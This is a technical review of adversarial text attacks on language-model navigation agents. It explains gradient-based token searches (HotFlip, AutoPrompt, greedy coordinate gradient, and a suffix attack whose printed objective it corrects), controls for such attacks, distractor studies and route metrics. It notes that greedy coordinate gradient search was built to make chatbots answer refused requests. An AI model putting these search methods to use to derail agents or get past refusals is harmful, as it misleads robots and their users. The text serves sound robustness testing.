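Automatic scores take very little effort per edit, and the simplest ones count shared words. The bakery sentence has 14 words, and both swaps in the table keep 13 of them, so the harmless edit and the route-changing edit get the same score. A full rewording such as "Go right at the first corner, after the bread shop" would score much worse than either, although it leads to the same place. Hahn and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues had people follow machine-written directions and found four common text-similarity measures (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr) ineffective for judging those directions against a reference text.

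Other scores turn words into vectors and compare the vectors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models*, require an attack text to keep the original meaning, because otherwise the attack is on a different text. They take the first subject, verb and object of each text as its core words and compute

$$D(t', t) = 1 - \cos\big(s(\omega_i(t')),\, s(\omega_i(t))\big), \quad i = 1, 2, 3$$

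where $t$ and $t'$ are the original and the attack text, $\omega_i$ is a core word and $s$ is its vector from word2vec, a program that places words used in similar contexts close together. For the bakery sentence, the core words would be roughly "walk" and "bakery", with no subject because the sentence is an order. "Right" isn't among them, so replacing it with "left" gives a distance of zero.

Including every word wouldn't solve the problem, because "left" and "right" occur in nearly the same contexts and tend to have similar vectors. Wulff and Cangelosi saw something similar in GR00T N1.7, one of their two models, where reversing direction words had some of the largest effects on the arm's movements but changed the model's internal representations comparatively little. They suggest that direction phrases lie close together in the space of word vectors.

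Dictionaries have their own limits. Wulff and Cangelosi had a language model propose synonyms and checked them against WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of word relations. This is a sensible filter, but "correct" is a synonym of "right" only when "right" doesn't mean a direction, and dictionaries don't contain facts about the route, such as how many shops are on the block. A similarity score can help a tester decide which edits people should look at first, but it can't establish that the route is unchanged.

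### Controls

An edit that preserves an instruction's meaning may still hurt the agent's performance for reasons unrelated to the attack's design. Researchers can test for these reasons with controls, which are other edits of the same instructions, run on the same routes with the same agent. If a control hurts performance clearly less than the attack does, it rules out the explanation it was meant to test.

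| Control | How to make it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words of equal length | Insert the same number of random tokens at the same spot | Any extra text of this length would do it |
| Random swaps | Replace the same number of words, chosen at random | Losing this many words of the directions would do it |
| Harmless paraphrase | Reword the passage and confirm the route with people | The agent fails at any unfamiliar wording |
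| Unoptimised edit in the same place | Write a similar edit by hand, or use the string the search started from | The position or type of text would do it without a search |

Equal length should mean an equal number of tokens, because a string of fragments can take up many more tokens than ordinary words. Random swaps also need a check for changed meaning, since they will sometimes replace a turn word. In the bakery sentence, one random swap in 14 replaces the "right" that sets the turn.

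*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) compared related, irrelevant and random text placed before a factual question. Irrelevant and random text both slightly lowered the models' scores for the correct answer, except in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Related text could help. For a question about the language of Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B's top answers were "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about the language of Russia steered it towards "Spanish". An inserted sentence about the street might likewise improve an agent's performance.

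With a control, the tester can split the damage into two parts. Let $TC$ be task completion, the share of runs that succeed. Then

$$TC_{\text{clean}} - TC_{\text{attack}} = (TC_{\text{clean}} - TC_{\text{control}}) + (TC_{\text{control}} - TC_{\text{attack}})$$

Suppose an agent completes 45% of routes with clean instructions, 38% with random words and 30% under attack. The attack appears to lower the completion rate by 15 points, but random words alone lower it by 7, so only the other 8 are evidence that the choice of words mattered.

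### Which words agents rely on

The damage from an edit also depends on whether the agent uses the edited word. Zhu and colleagues tested nine agents that predate the use of large language models for this task and were trained on complete instructions. They replaced either the object words (all nouns) or six direction words ("left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop") with a mask token. As a control, they masked the same number of random words and averaged the results over five repetitions. On Touchdown, task completion changed relative to each agent's unedited score as follows.

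| Agent | Unedited | Direction words hidden | Random control | Object words hidden | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCONCAT | 11.8% | −73% | −22% | −34% | −44% |
| ARC | 15.2% | −90% | −23% | −36% | −55% |
| VLN-Transformer | 16.1% | −45% | −8% | −6% | −15% |

Hiding random words hurt RCONCAT and ARC more than hiding landmark words did, so their falls of 34% and 36% don't show that they rely heavily on landmarks. Hiding direction words did far more harm than hiding random ones. However, the direction words include "stop", and ARC has a separate component for deciding when to stop, which may explain its 90% fall. Hiding number words made little difference. Indoors, hiding object words and hiding direction words each did more harm than the matching random control in all six agents.

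Schumann and Riezler repeated the outdoor experiment with their own agent, ORAR, but hid the words during training as well as testing. Hiding object words had almost no effect. Hiding direction words lowered task completion, but ORAR still did well, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agents had completed 45 to 90% fewer routes. Schumann and Riezler think their agent learned to infer the missing directions from the rest of the text. Their experiment measures how much the remaining words can replace the hidden ones. Hiding words only at test time is closer to an attack, because the agent has not been trained on altered instructions.

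Agents built on newer models seem to use a wider range of cues. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied four indoor agents that use models trained on both images and text. They deleted words or replaced them with antonyms, blurred parts of the images, and measured how far the agent's planned path moved:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}(p_j, \tilde p_j) + \lambda\,\angle(\phi_j, \tilde\phi_j)\Big]$$

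Here $p_j$ and $\phi_j$ are the position and heading after each of the $h$ planned moves, the tilde marks the same quantities after the edit, MSE is the squared difference in position, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of turning. All four agents responded to the instruction, the current view and the remembered images. In examples from one agent, CorrectNav, the most influential words included the landmark words "kitchen" and "doors" as well as "stop" and "through". Only about 40 to 60% of the image regions that most affected the agents' moves lay within areas that people had marked as important. Changing something that a person would consider irrelevant may therefore alter the path.

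Wulff and Cangelosi sampled 10,000 moments from recorded robot-arm tasks and tried five kinds of edit on two current models. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, and comparatively little to rewording or to absent objects. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the error against the original demonstration, which they say shows whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. The same is true of $\delta$, since a large value for a reversed turn word may only mean that the agent understood the changed instruction.

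### Distraction by irrelevant text

Inserting text with no route information tests whether the agent can ignore it, an ability researchers have studied mostly with maths problems. Shi and colleagues took 100 school problems that earlier models could solve and added one irrelevant sentence just before each question. Some of the sentences were on the problem's topic and others were off-topic, such as one about a person's shoe size. With step-by-step prompting, the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It did worse with on-topic sentences (63.1%) than with off-topic ones (80.7%). Telling it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score on the altered problems to 77.8%.

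Shi and colleagues tried an average of about 40 sentences on each problem, and the model got only 6% of the problems right every time. Someone who kept the worst sentence for each problem could therefore have made the model fail on more than nine problems in ten, without any optimisation. An attack that searches through many candidates has the same advantage, so a fair random control gets as many tries as the attack and also keeps its worst result.

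The models in that experiment are now old, but later ones have had the same problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from a graph of quantities. They fixed the path to the solution before adding distractors, which guarantees that the answer stays the same. On problems with five reasoning steps, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen reduced the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Added distractors increased errors faster on problems that needed more steps, which is worrying for routes of about 40 moves. A tester could use the same method for navigation by fixing the route on the street graph and then adding only facts that affect none of its turns.

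Distractors can also mislead models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave such models random documents, unrelated chat history and misleading passages related to the question. The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. An attack that inserts plausible remarks about streets therefore needs a harder control than a sentence about shoe sizes.

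*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to navigation. Models read a list of moves and turns and had to name the final heading. The hardest version was longer and included distracting details. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 Flash were right in all 100 trials, GPT-4o in 53 and Gemini-2.0 Flash in 42. These scores suggest real progress, but they can't isolate the effect of irrelevant text, because the hardest version changed the length and the distractors together and GPT-5 got only 82 right on the medium version, which had no distractors.

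In another of their tasks, a model had to choose a way out of a burning building, and the hard prompt mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 trials and usually went for the materials in the rest, while the older Gemini-2.0 Flash always chose the exit. The added text introduced a second goal without changing where the exit was. Before calling such an insertion irrelevant, a tester would need to find out whether people given the same prompt still head for the exit.

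## Finding harmful edits with the model's gradients

Shi and colleagues found their most damaging sentences by trying about 40 on each maths problem. An attacker who has a model's weights can search much faster by computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which a score of the model's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. The suffix attack of Wen and colleagues uses gradients to choose its words. Its score is a loss,

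$$\mathcal{L}(x_t, a_t) = -\log P_{LLM}(a_t \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the prompt at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the correct move. The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct move a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. An edit that makes the correct move less likely therefore raises the loss.

### Why text is harder to perturb than an image

An attacker can raise or lower a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount. The gradient shows which direction is harmful for every pixel at once, and thousands of tiny changes can together cause a wrong classification while the picture looks the same to a person. Text doesn't allow tiny changes, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and no token lies halfway between "left" and "right".

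Trying every possible edit would take too long because each one needs its own run of the model. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so an average Map2Seq instruction of 55 tokens allows about 1.8 million single replacements, and a suffix of only three tokens has about 33 trillion possible forms.

Wen and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. The first is to directly adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model converts the token into, as if those numbers were pixels. The adjusted numbers usually match no real token, however, and most deployed models accept only text, so an algorithm called PEZ projects the numbers back onto real tokens during the search. The second is to work only with real tokens and use the gradient only to guess which replacement would do the most harm. The suffix attack takes this approach, which began with a method for fooling news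 classifiers.

### HotFlip: one gradient for every possible swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked with a classifier that reads text letter by letter. They wrote each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every letter of the alphabet, in which the entry for the current letter is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping letter $a$ for letter $b$ at position $i$ then means subtracting 1 from the entry for $a$ and adding 1 to the entry for $b$. If the loss changed at a constant rate along the way, the swap would change it by

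$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The attacker gets every derivative in this formula by running the model once and then doing one backward pass, which computes the gradient. This lets the attacker estimate the effect of every swap at every position with roughly the computation needed to test a few, and then pick the swap with the largest estimated increase.

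Ebrahimi and colleagues computed a new gradient after each change to the text, because each change alters the effect of the next. They compared a greedy search, which always takes the best single change, with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts and extends each one. The beam search made the classifier assign a wrong category with at least 90% confidence to more than nine articles in ten, and the greedy search did worse. A greedy search can miss a pair of edits that have little effect until they are combined, so failing to find a harmful edit this way doesn't show that none exists.

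The method works for whole words too, but then the edits often change the meaning. After changing letters, Ebrahimi and colleagues had people classify the articles, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, by contrast, changes the right answer, and they point out that the model ought to respond to it. For words they therefore allowed a swap only if the two had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they left very common function words alone. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses HotFlip to generate training sentences for a classifier of user requests, writes the similarity and part-of-speech conditions into the search:

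$$\max_{i,\,b}\; \nabla_x \mathcal{L}^{\top} v_{ib} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(w_a, w_b) \ge T \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{POS}(w_a) = \mathrm{POS}(w_b)$$

Here $v_{ib}$ is the swap written as a vector, $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the old and new words, sim is the similarity of their vectors, $T$ is a threshold and POS is the part of speech. Under their own conditions, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Harmful swaps that preserve meaning were rare, at least for that small classifier and with one or two words changed. In navigation instructions, these conditions could still allow a swap of "left" for "right".

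### A ranking worked by hand

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. By the chain rule, the derivative for a token's one-hot entry equals the dot product of that token's embedding with the gradient $g$ at that position. The estimate then becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

with $e_a$ the embedding of the current word and $e_b$ that of the candidate. Suppose that the gradient is $(0.6, -0.2)$, the current word is $(1, 0)$, and the model gives the correct move a probability of 50%. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the last two columns show what the model might return if the attacker ran it on each edited prompt.

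| Candidate | Difference from current word | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss | Probability of the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.8 | −0.3 | 67% |
| (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30% |

An attacker who wants a wrong move would choose $(2, 0)$ based on the estimates, but the exact scores put $(1, -2)$ ahead. The order can change because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current word, and the slope may change over the large step to a new word. The estimated fall of 0.8 for $(0, 1)$ is impossible because the loss starts at 0.69, and a negative loss would put the probability of the correct move above 100%. The estimate still identifies $(0, 1)$ as the one candidate that helps the agent.

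In a long prompt, the effect of a new word depends on the words around it. A single gradient captures this only for small changes to the current text.

### AutoPrompt: exact scores for a shortlist

If estimates are cheap but unreliable and exact scores are reliable but expensive, the attacker can use the estimates to make a shortlist and compute exact scores only for that. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, did this for a peaceful purpose. They wanted to find out what a language model knows without training it further, and searched for extra tokens that would bring out the right answer. For one of the added tokens at a time, they made the shortlist

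$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\, e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \,\right]$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, $y$ is the right answer and $k$ is the length of the shortlist. They then ran the model once for each shortlisted token and kept the prompt that gave $y$ the highest probability. The formula leaves out the current word because subtracting the same amount from every candidate doesn't affect the order. In the toy ranking, the candidates score 1.2, −0.2 and 1.0 before the attacker subtracts the current word's 0.6.

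The tokens that this search finds often make no sense to a person. Even so, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, judged film reviews with 91.4% accuracy when given these tokens, compared with 85.2% when given a handwritten prompt. Shin and colleagues didn't change the model's weights, so the improvement came from the added tokens alone. An attacker can use the same sensitivity to added tokens to make a model's predictions worse.

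Shin and colleagues also looked for tokens that worked on many inputs. They used one batch of examples to shortlist tokens, a separate batch to score them, and held-out examples to choose the final prompt. An attacker who adds a string to a stored route faces a similar task, because the string must work in about 40 different prompts.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues adapted the method in 2023 to make chatbots answer requests that they would normally refuse. Their loss, which the search tries to lower, is the negative log probability of a reply the attacker wants. AutoPrompt chooses one position in the text and compares words for it. Greedy coordinate gradient search instead makes a shortlist for every position, or coordinate, that the attacker may edit. It scores a random sample of these replacements exactly, makes the best one, and repeats the process with a new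 gradient. Considering every position lets the search make its next change wherever the sample shows the most progress, and sampling limits the number of exact scores it has to compute.

The formulas in the first version of Wen and colleagues' paper follow this method closely. Wen and colleagues first add tokens to the prompt, which gives a starting text $\hat{x}$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of those tokens' positions and $e_i$ the one-hot vector at position $i$. In slightly simplified notation, one cycle runs as follows.

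1. Rank the possible replacements at each position by gradient and keep the first $k$: $\;\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\big(-\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}(\hat{x})\big)$ for every $i \in \mathcal{S}$.
2. Combine these lists and draw a random subset $\mathcal{X}_B$.
3. Run the model on the prompt with each replacement in $\mathcal{X}_B$ and record the exact loss.
4. Keep the best replacement: $\;\bar{x} = \arg\min_{\bar{x} \in \mathcal{X}_B} \mathcal{L}(x_t \oplus \bar{x}, a_t)$.

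The symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts. The symbol $\bar{x}$ stands for a single replacement token in the last step but for the whole suffix elsewhere in the paper.

The loss in these formulas covers one prompt and one correct move, which is enough for an attacker who can fit a new suffix at every step. To find a string that stays in the instruction for the whole run, a tester would have to average the loss over many prompts, as Shin and colleagues did over their batches. Prompts recorded on a clean run would be enough to find the string. But the tester can't use them to learn how the agent behaves after its first mistake, because it then sees streets that were not on the clean run.

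### Which positions an insertion or a swap may change

The same cycle can produce suffixes, insertions and swaps. The attacker only has to change $\mathcal{S}$.

| Attack | Positions in $\mathcal{S}$ | Text at the start of the search | User's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Added tokens at the end of the prompt | Placeholder tokens | All remain |
| Insertion | Added tokens at a chosen place | Placeholder tokens | All remain |
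| Swap | Some tokens of the existing text | The user's own words | Some disappear |

An attacker who inserts words has to choose the position in a separate step. A gradient exists only for tokens already in the prompt, so the search can't rank a gap between two words until the tester puts a placeholder there. Comparing several gaps takes several searches. A report on an insertion attack should therefore give the number of positions the tester tried, since keeping the most damaging of ten results makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would.

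For a swap, one gradient ranks the positions and the new words together, which lets the search efficiently find the words that the agent depends on, including turn words. Replacing a turn word changes the route, so the tester has to exclude turn words from $\mathcal{S}$ or work out the correct move again after each swap.

### The sign of the loss

Wen and colleagues explain in the first version that the attack lowers the probability of the correct move. They print its objective as

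$$\min_{\bar{x} \in X} \mathcal{L}(x_t \oplus \bar{x}, a_t)$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible suffixes. But the loss is the negative logarithm of that same probability, so minimising it makes the correct move *more* likely. The ranking and the final selection point the same way as the objective. With the invented numbers above, the printed formulas would pick $(0, 1)$ and raise the probability of the correct move from 50% to 67%. Someone who programmed the attack exactly as printed would be searching for text that helps the agent at that step.

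There are two plausible repairs. One is to maximise the loss,

$$\max_{\bar{x} \in X} \mathcal{L}(x_t \oplus \bar{x}, a_t)$$

and to reverse the ranking and the final selection to match. The attack then pushes the agent away from the correct move without favouring any particular wrong one. The other repair is to keep the minimum and replace the correct move with a wrong move $b$ that the attacker has chosen:

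$$\min_{\bar{x} \in X} \mathcal{L}(x_t \oplus \bar{x}, b), \qquad b \neq a_t$$

Maximising fits the paper's explanation better, since the paper never mentions a chosen wrong move, but targeting a wrong move fits the history of the method. AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient search raise the probability of a wanted output, and the minus signs are correct for that purpose. Wen and colleagues may have introduced the error by taking formulas for producing a wanted output and inserting the move they wanted to prevent.

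The two repairs can select different edits. Suppose the correct move starts with a probability of 50%. One edit lowers it to 30% and leaves three wrong moves at 20% each and another at 10%. A second edit lowers it only to 40% but raises "stop" to 45%. A search that maximises the loss selects the first edit, but the agent still makes the correct move because 30% is the highest of the five probabilities. A search aimed at "stop" selects the second edit, and the agent halts. Testers should therefore record how often the move changes as well as how far the loss rises.

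The drop in performance that Wen and colleagues measured doesn't show which formula they ran, since either repair of the printed formula could cause one. It doesn't strictly rule out the printed formula either, because a suffix that makes "forward" more likely in the middle of a block, where it is correct, might also make it more likely at the next corner, where it is wrong. Computing the probability of the correct move before and after the edit, on the prompts used in the search, would settle the question.

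Anyone working from the revised version should compare the signs in its objective, ranking and final selection, because correcting only one isn't enough. If a programmer changes the final selection to a maximum but not the ranking, the search will compute exact scores for the candidates that seem to help the agent most and then choose the least helpful of those.

### Why an edit may work on another model

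An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can search by feedback, as *PINA* does, or make the edit on an open model and hope that it transfers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, describes trigger phrases that Wallace and colleagues found by white-box search and that transferred to other models. Wen and colleagues found that suffixes made on LLaMA and Vicuna lowered the scores of agents running on GPT-3.5, and that those made on LLaMA also lowered the scores of agents running on GPT-4.

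They suggest that language models may rely on similar linguistic patterns, so that the same text disturbs several of them. This is plausible because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. In a second invented example, another model has the same three candidate words and the same current word, but its gradient is $(0.5, 0.1)$. The estimated changes in its loss are then 0.5 for $(2, 0)$, −0.4 for $(0, 1)$ and −0.2 for $(1, -2)$. The word $(2, 0)$ is harmful to both models, but $(1, -2)$, which had the highest exact score on the first model, would probably help the second. A more thorough search on one model can therefore produce an edit that fits only that model.

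Nobody has shown that the gradients of LLaMA and GPT-4 resemble each other in this way, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's weights. Wen and colleagues measured transfer but not its cause, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They also found that suffixes made on LLaMA tended to do more damage than those made on Vicuna, and suggested that differences in training data, architecture or optimisation may explain this. Architecture is an unlikely explanation, since the two models have the same one.

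Shared ancestry is a more specific explanation for some of the results. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so LLaMA, Vicuna and the fine-tuned versions of VELMA probably have similar gradients. Shared ancestry can't explain the effect on the GPT models.

Any string of meaningless tokens in the prompt might make an agent navigate worse, in which case the gradient search contributed little or nothing to those results. The result for LM-Nav gives some reason to suspect this. When Wen and colleagues added a suffix made on LLaMA to LM-Nav's instructions, LM-Nav failed more often, even though it uses GPT-3 only to list landmarks and never to choose a move. The suffix was designed to make one move less probable, so it is not obvious why it would spoil a list of landmarks, unless it disrupts how GPT-3 processes the text in general or adds false entries to the list.

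Testing the placeholder tokens from which the search started, as an unoptimised control, would separate these explanations. If the placeholders reduce GPT-4's performance as much as the finished suffix does, nothing the search found using LLaMA has transferred. If the finished suffix does clearly more damage, the models share some weakness, and repeating the search on several unrelated open models would show how common it is. The tester should also recount the tokens for the target model, because the suffix is passed on as text, and a model with a different vocabulary may split it into different tokens from those the search selected.

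## Measuring how far a route goes wrong

Whether a finished suffix does more damage than its placeholder tokens depends partly on how the tester measures damage. An edit can make an agent stop in the wrong place, take the wrong street at a corner, or reach the right place by another route, and most measures detect only some of these changes. The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper reports shortest path distance (SPD), key point accuracy (KPA) and task completion (TC). The revised version reports seven measures, but the full list is unconfirmed, so any figure quoted from it should include the measure's definition.

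An invented route with five intersections helps compare the measures. The streets form a regular grid, with a panorama at every intersection and another halfway along every block, so each block is two edges long. The agent starts half a block south of the first intersection, facing north. It must turn right at the first intersection, go straight through the second, turn left at the third, go straight through the fourth, turn right at the fifth and stop halfway along the next block. The route is 10 edges long, and no shorter route exists.

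In the clean run, the agent does exactly this. In the lost run, an edit makes it go straight on at the third intersection. It then follows the remaining directions on the wrong streets and stops. In the parallel run, a different edit makes it turn left one intersection early. It walks up the parallel street for two blocks, turns right and happens to reach the goal. All three runs are 10 edges long, so trajectory length, the total distance travelled, doesn't distinguish them.

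### Distance from the goal

Shortest path distance is an average over $N$ routes,

$$SPD = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(v_i, g_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the node at which the agent stopped, $g_i$ is the goal and $d$ is the distance between them along the street graph. As Chen and colleagues define it, SPD ignores turns and the agent's final heading. The lost run ends 8 edges from the goal. An agent that never moved would score 10, which is only a little worse, although it would have made no progress at all.

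Map2Seq routes are 35 to 45 nodes long, so an agent that never moved would have an SPD of roughly 34 to 44. VELMA with LLaMA-2 has a clean SPD of 36.7 on Map2Seq in the first version of Wen and colleagues' paper. We can learn little from a further rise under attack, because the agent already finishes about as far from the goal as it started, on average.

Navigation error (NE) is usually another name for the same quantity. *NavHint* (2024) defines it as the mean shortest-path distance from the agent's final position to the goal. But *PINA* defines it once as the final distance to the target and elsewhere as the largest straight-line distance between the path flown and the reference path. In the lost run, the final distance is 8 edges along the streets or 5.8 in a straight line, and the largest distance from the reference path is 4.1. The parallel run has a final distance of zero but strays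 2 edges from the reference path.

Task completion applies a threshold to the distance:

$$TC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d(v_i, g_i) \le 1\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Indoor studies use a success rate defined the same way, typically with a threshold of three metres, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). TC doesn't distinguish an agent that stops two panoramas past the door from one that ends up across town. The survey also defines an oracle success rate, which counts a run as a success if it comes within the threshold at any point. If an attack lowers TC but doesn't change the oracle rate, the agent is still finding the goal, and the edit has mainly made it fail to stop there.

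### Decisions at the corners

Key point accuracy is

$$KPA = \frac{\text{correct decisions at key points}}{\text{key points}}$$

and the result depends heavily on what goes into the denominator. Schumann and colleagues include the initial step, the intersections along the correct route and the target location. Wen and colleagues include only the intersections. For VELMA-GPT-4 on Touchdown without an attack, both papers print an SPD of 21.8 and a TC of 10.0%, but Schumann and colleagues give a KPA of 56.1% and Wen and colleagues 38.7%. Since the other two figures match, the change of definition probably explains most of the 17-point gap.

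Neither definition specifies how to count key points that the agent never reaches. In the lost run, the agent chooses correctly at two of the three intersections it reaches. Its KPA over intersections is 67% if the tester leaves out the two it never reaches and 40% if they count as errors. With the start and the target included, the figures are 75% and 43%, so the same run's KPA can be as low as 40% or as high as 75%.

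KPA is also a poor guide to where the agent ends up. The parallel run goes wrong at the second intersection, misses the third and fourth, and leaves the fifth by the correct street. Both it and the lost run therefore have two correct intersections, but only the parallel run reaches the destination.

A tester can avoid unreached corners by placing the model at every key point with the correct history in its prompt. The tester can then estimate accuracy at each corner, but can't observe what the agent does after a mistake. KPA should still be compared with the score of a trivial strategy, because an agent that always went forward would be right at two of the five corners in the invented route. Schumann and colleagues included this baseline, and even the largest model in OPT, an older family of language models, was barely competitive with it.

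### Comparing whole paths

Success weighted by path length (SPL) reduces the credit for a successful run if the agent took a longer way than necessary:

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) introduced SPL and recommended it as the primary measure of navigation performance. In the SPL formula, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path taken.

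SPL is a problem for security testing because it mixes two kinds of harm. In examples from *SmallPlan* (2025), an agent can score 0.5 either by succeeding on half its routes with optimal paths or by succeeding on all of them with paths twice as long as necessary. A tester therefore couldn't tell from the score alone whether an attack had stopped robots from reaching their goals or made them take longer paths. SPL also doesn't penalise pausing or turning on the spot, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, so an edit that made a robot spin at every corner could leave its SPL unchanged. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between datasets with very different route lengths, because a long route leaves more room for sloppiness than a short one.

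SPL gives the parallel run full marks, because its path is as short as the correct one. This is a reasonable verdict if the owner only wants a parcel delivered. It is a bad one if the instruction was meant to keep the robot off a particular street. Chen and colleagues designed success weighted by edit distance (SED) for tasks in which a specific path is correct:

$$SED = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(\bar e_i, \hat e_i)}{\max(|\bar e_i|, |\hat e_i|)}\right)$$

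Here $\bar e_i$ and $\hat e_i$ are the correct and actual sequences of panoramas, $|\cdot|$ is the length of a sequence, and lev is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The parallel run differs from the correct route in 5 of its 11 panoramas, so its SED is $1 - 5/11 = 0.55$. SED penalizes a wrong panorama equally whether it is across the road or a mile away, and it gives every failed run zero.

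Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) takes the distances into account. It matches the panoramas of the two paths in order, allowing one panorama to match several on the other path, and chooses the matching $W$ with the smallest total distance:

$$nDTW(R, Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\min_W \sum_{(i,j) \in W} d(r_i, q_j)}{|R|\; d_{th}}\right)$$

$R$ is the reference path with $|R|$ panoramas, $Q$ is the path taken and $d_{th}$ is the success threshold. In the lost run, the first six panoramas match the reference. The remaining five pairs of panoramas are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 edges apart, a total of 28. nDTW is $\exp(-28/11) = 0.08$ with a threshold of one edge but 0.43 with a threshold of three, so an nDTW figure means little without its threshold.

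*General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) introduced nDTW and found that human judges preferred it to the other measures of path similarity. SDTW is each run's nDTW multiplied by its success indicator, so, like SED, it is zero for every failure. This makes it less informative for attacks, because nearly all the interesting runs are failures and SDTW doesn't show how far each one strayed from the route.

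Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) asks how much of the reference path the agent came near, and whether its own path had a suitable length:

$$CLS = PC \cdot \frac{PC \cdot L_R}{PC \cdot L_R + |PC \cdot L_R - L_Q|}, \qquad PC = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \exp\left(-\frac{d(r, Q)}{d_{th}}\right)$$

$PC$ is the path coverage, $d(r, Q)$ is the distance from a reference panorama to the nearest point of the path taken, and $L_R$ and $L_Q$ are the lengths of the two paths. CLS ignores order, so an agent that walked the whole route from the goal to the start would score 1.

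The scores for the three runs, with a threshold of one edge and with unreached intersections counted as errors in KPA, are as follows.

| Measure | Clean run | Parallel run | Lost run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| TC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| KPA, intersections only | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| SPL | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SED | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| nDTW | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| CLS | 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

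The parallel run gets a perfect score on SPD, TC and SPL, the same KPA as the lost run, and nearly the same CLS. I'd report TC, SPD and nDTW, which measure arrival, final distance and fidelity to the route. If a swap changes the route, the reference path has to be the one the edited instruction describes.

### How small errors compound

If an agent has to choose correctly at $n$ corners and each choice is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it makes all of them correctly with probability

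$$P(\text{all correct}) = q^n$$

On routes with five intersections, an agent with 90% accuracy at each intersection completes 59% of routes. An attack that lowers its accuracy to 70% lowers task completion to 17%, so a 20-point drop in accuracy causes a 42-point drop in completion. This is why LLaMA-2 could make most of its decisions on Map2Seq correctly and still complete very few routes.

An agent's decisions are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate TC. VELMA-RBL has a KPA of 79.5% on the Map2Seq development routes. Each of these routes has at least five key points, counting the start, the target and at least three intersections. If the decisions were independent, TC would be at most 32%, but the agent completes 45% of the routes.

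The difference likely has a few causes. Some instructions are easier than others. If an agent is always right on half of its routes and 80% accurate on the rest, its average accuracy is 90%, but it completes 66% of five-corner routes instead of 59%. Errors also cluster within a run, because an agent that has taken a wrong turn is on streets that its instruction doesn't describe. Further errors in a failed run lower KPA but not TC. Finally, VELMA can turn around, so it can sometimes recover from a wrong move.

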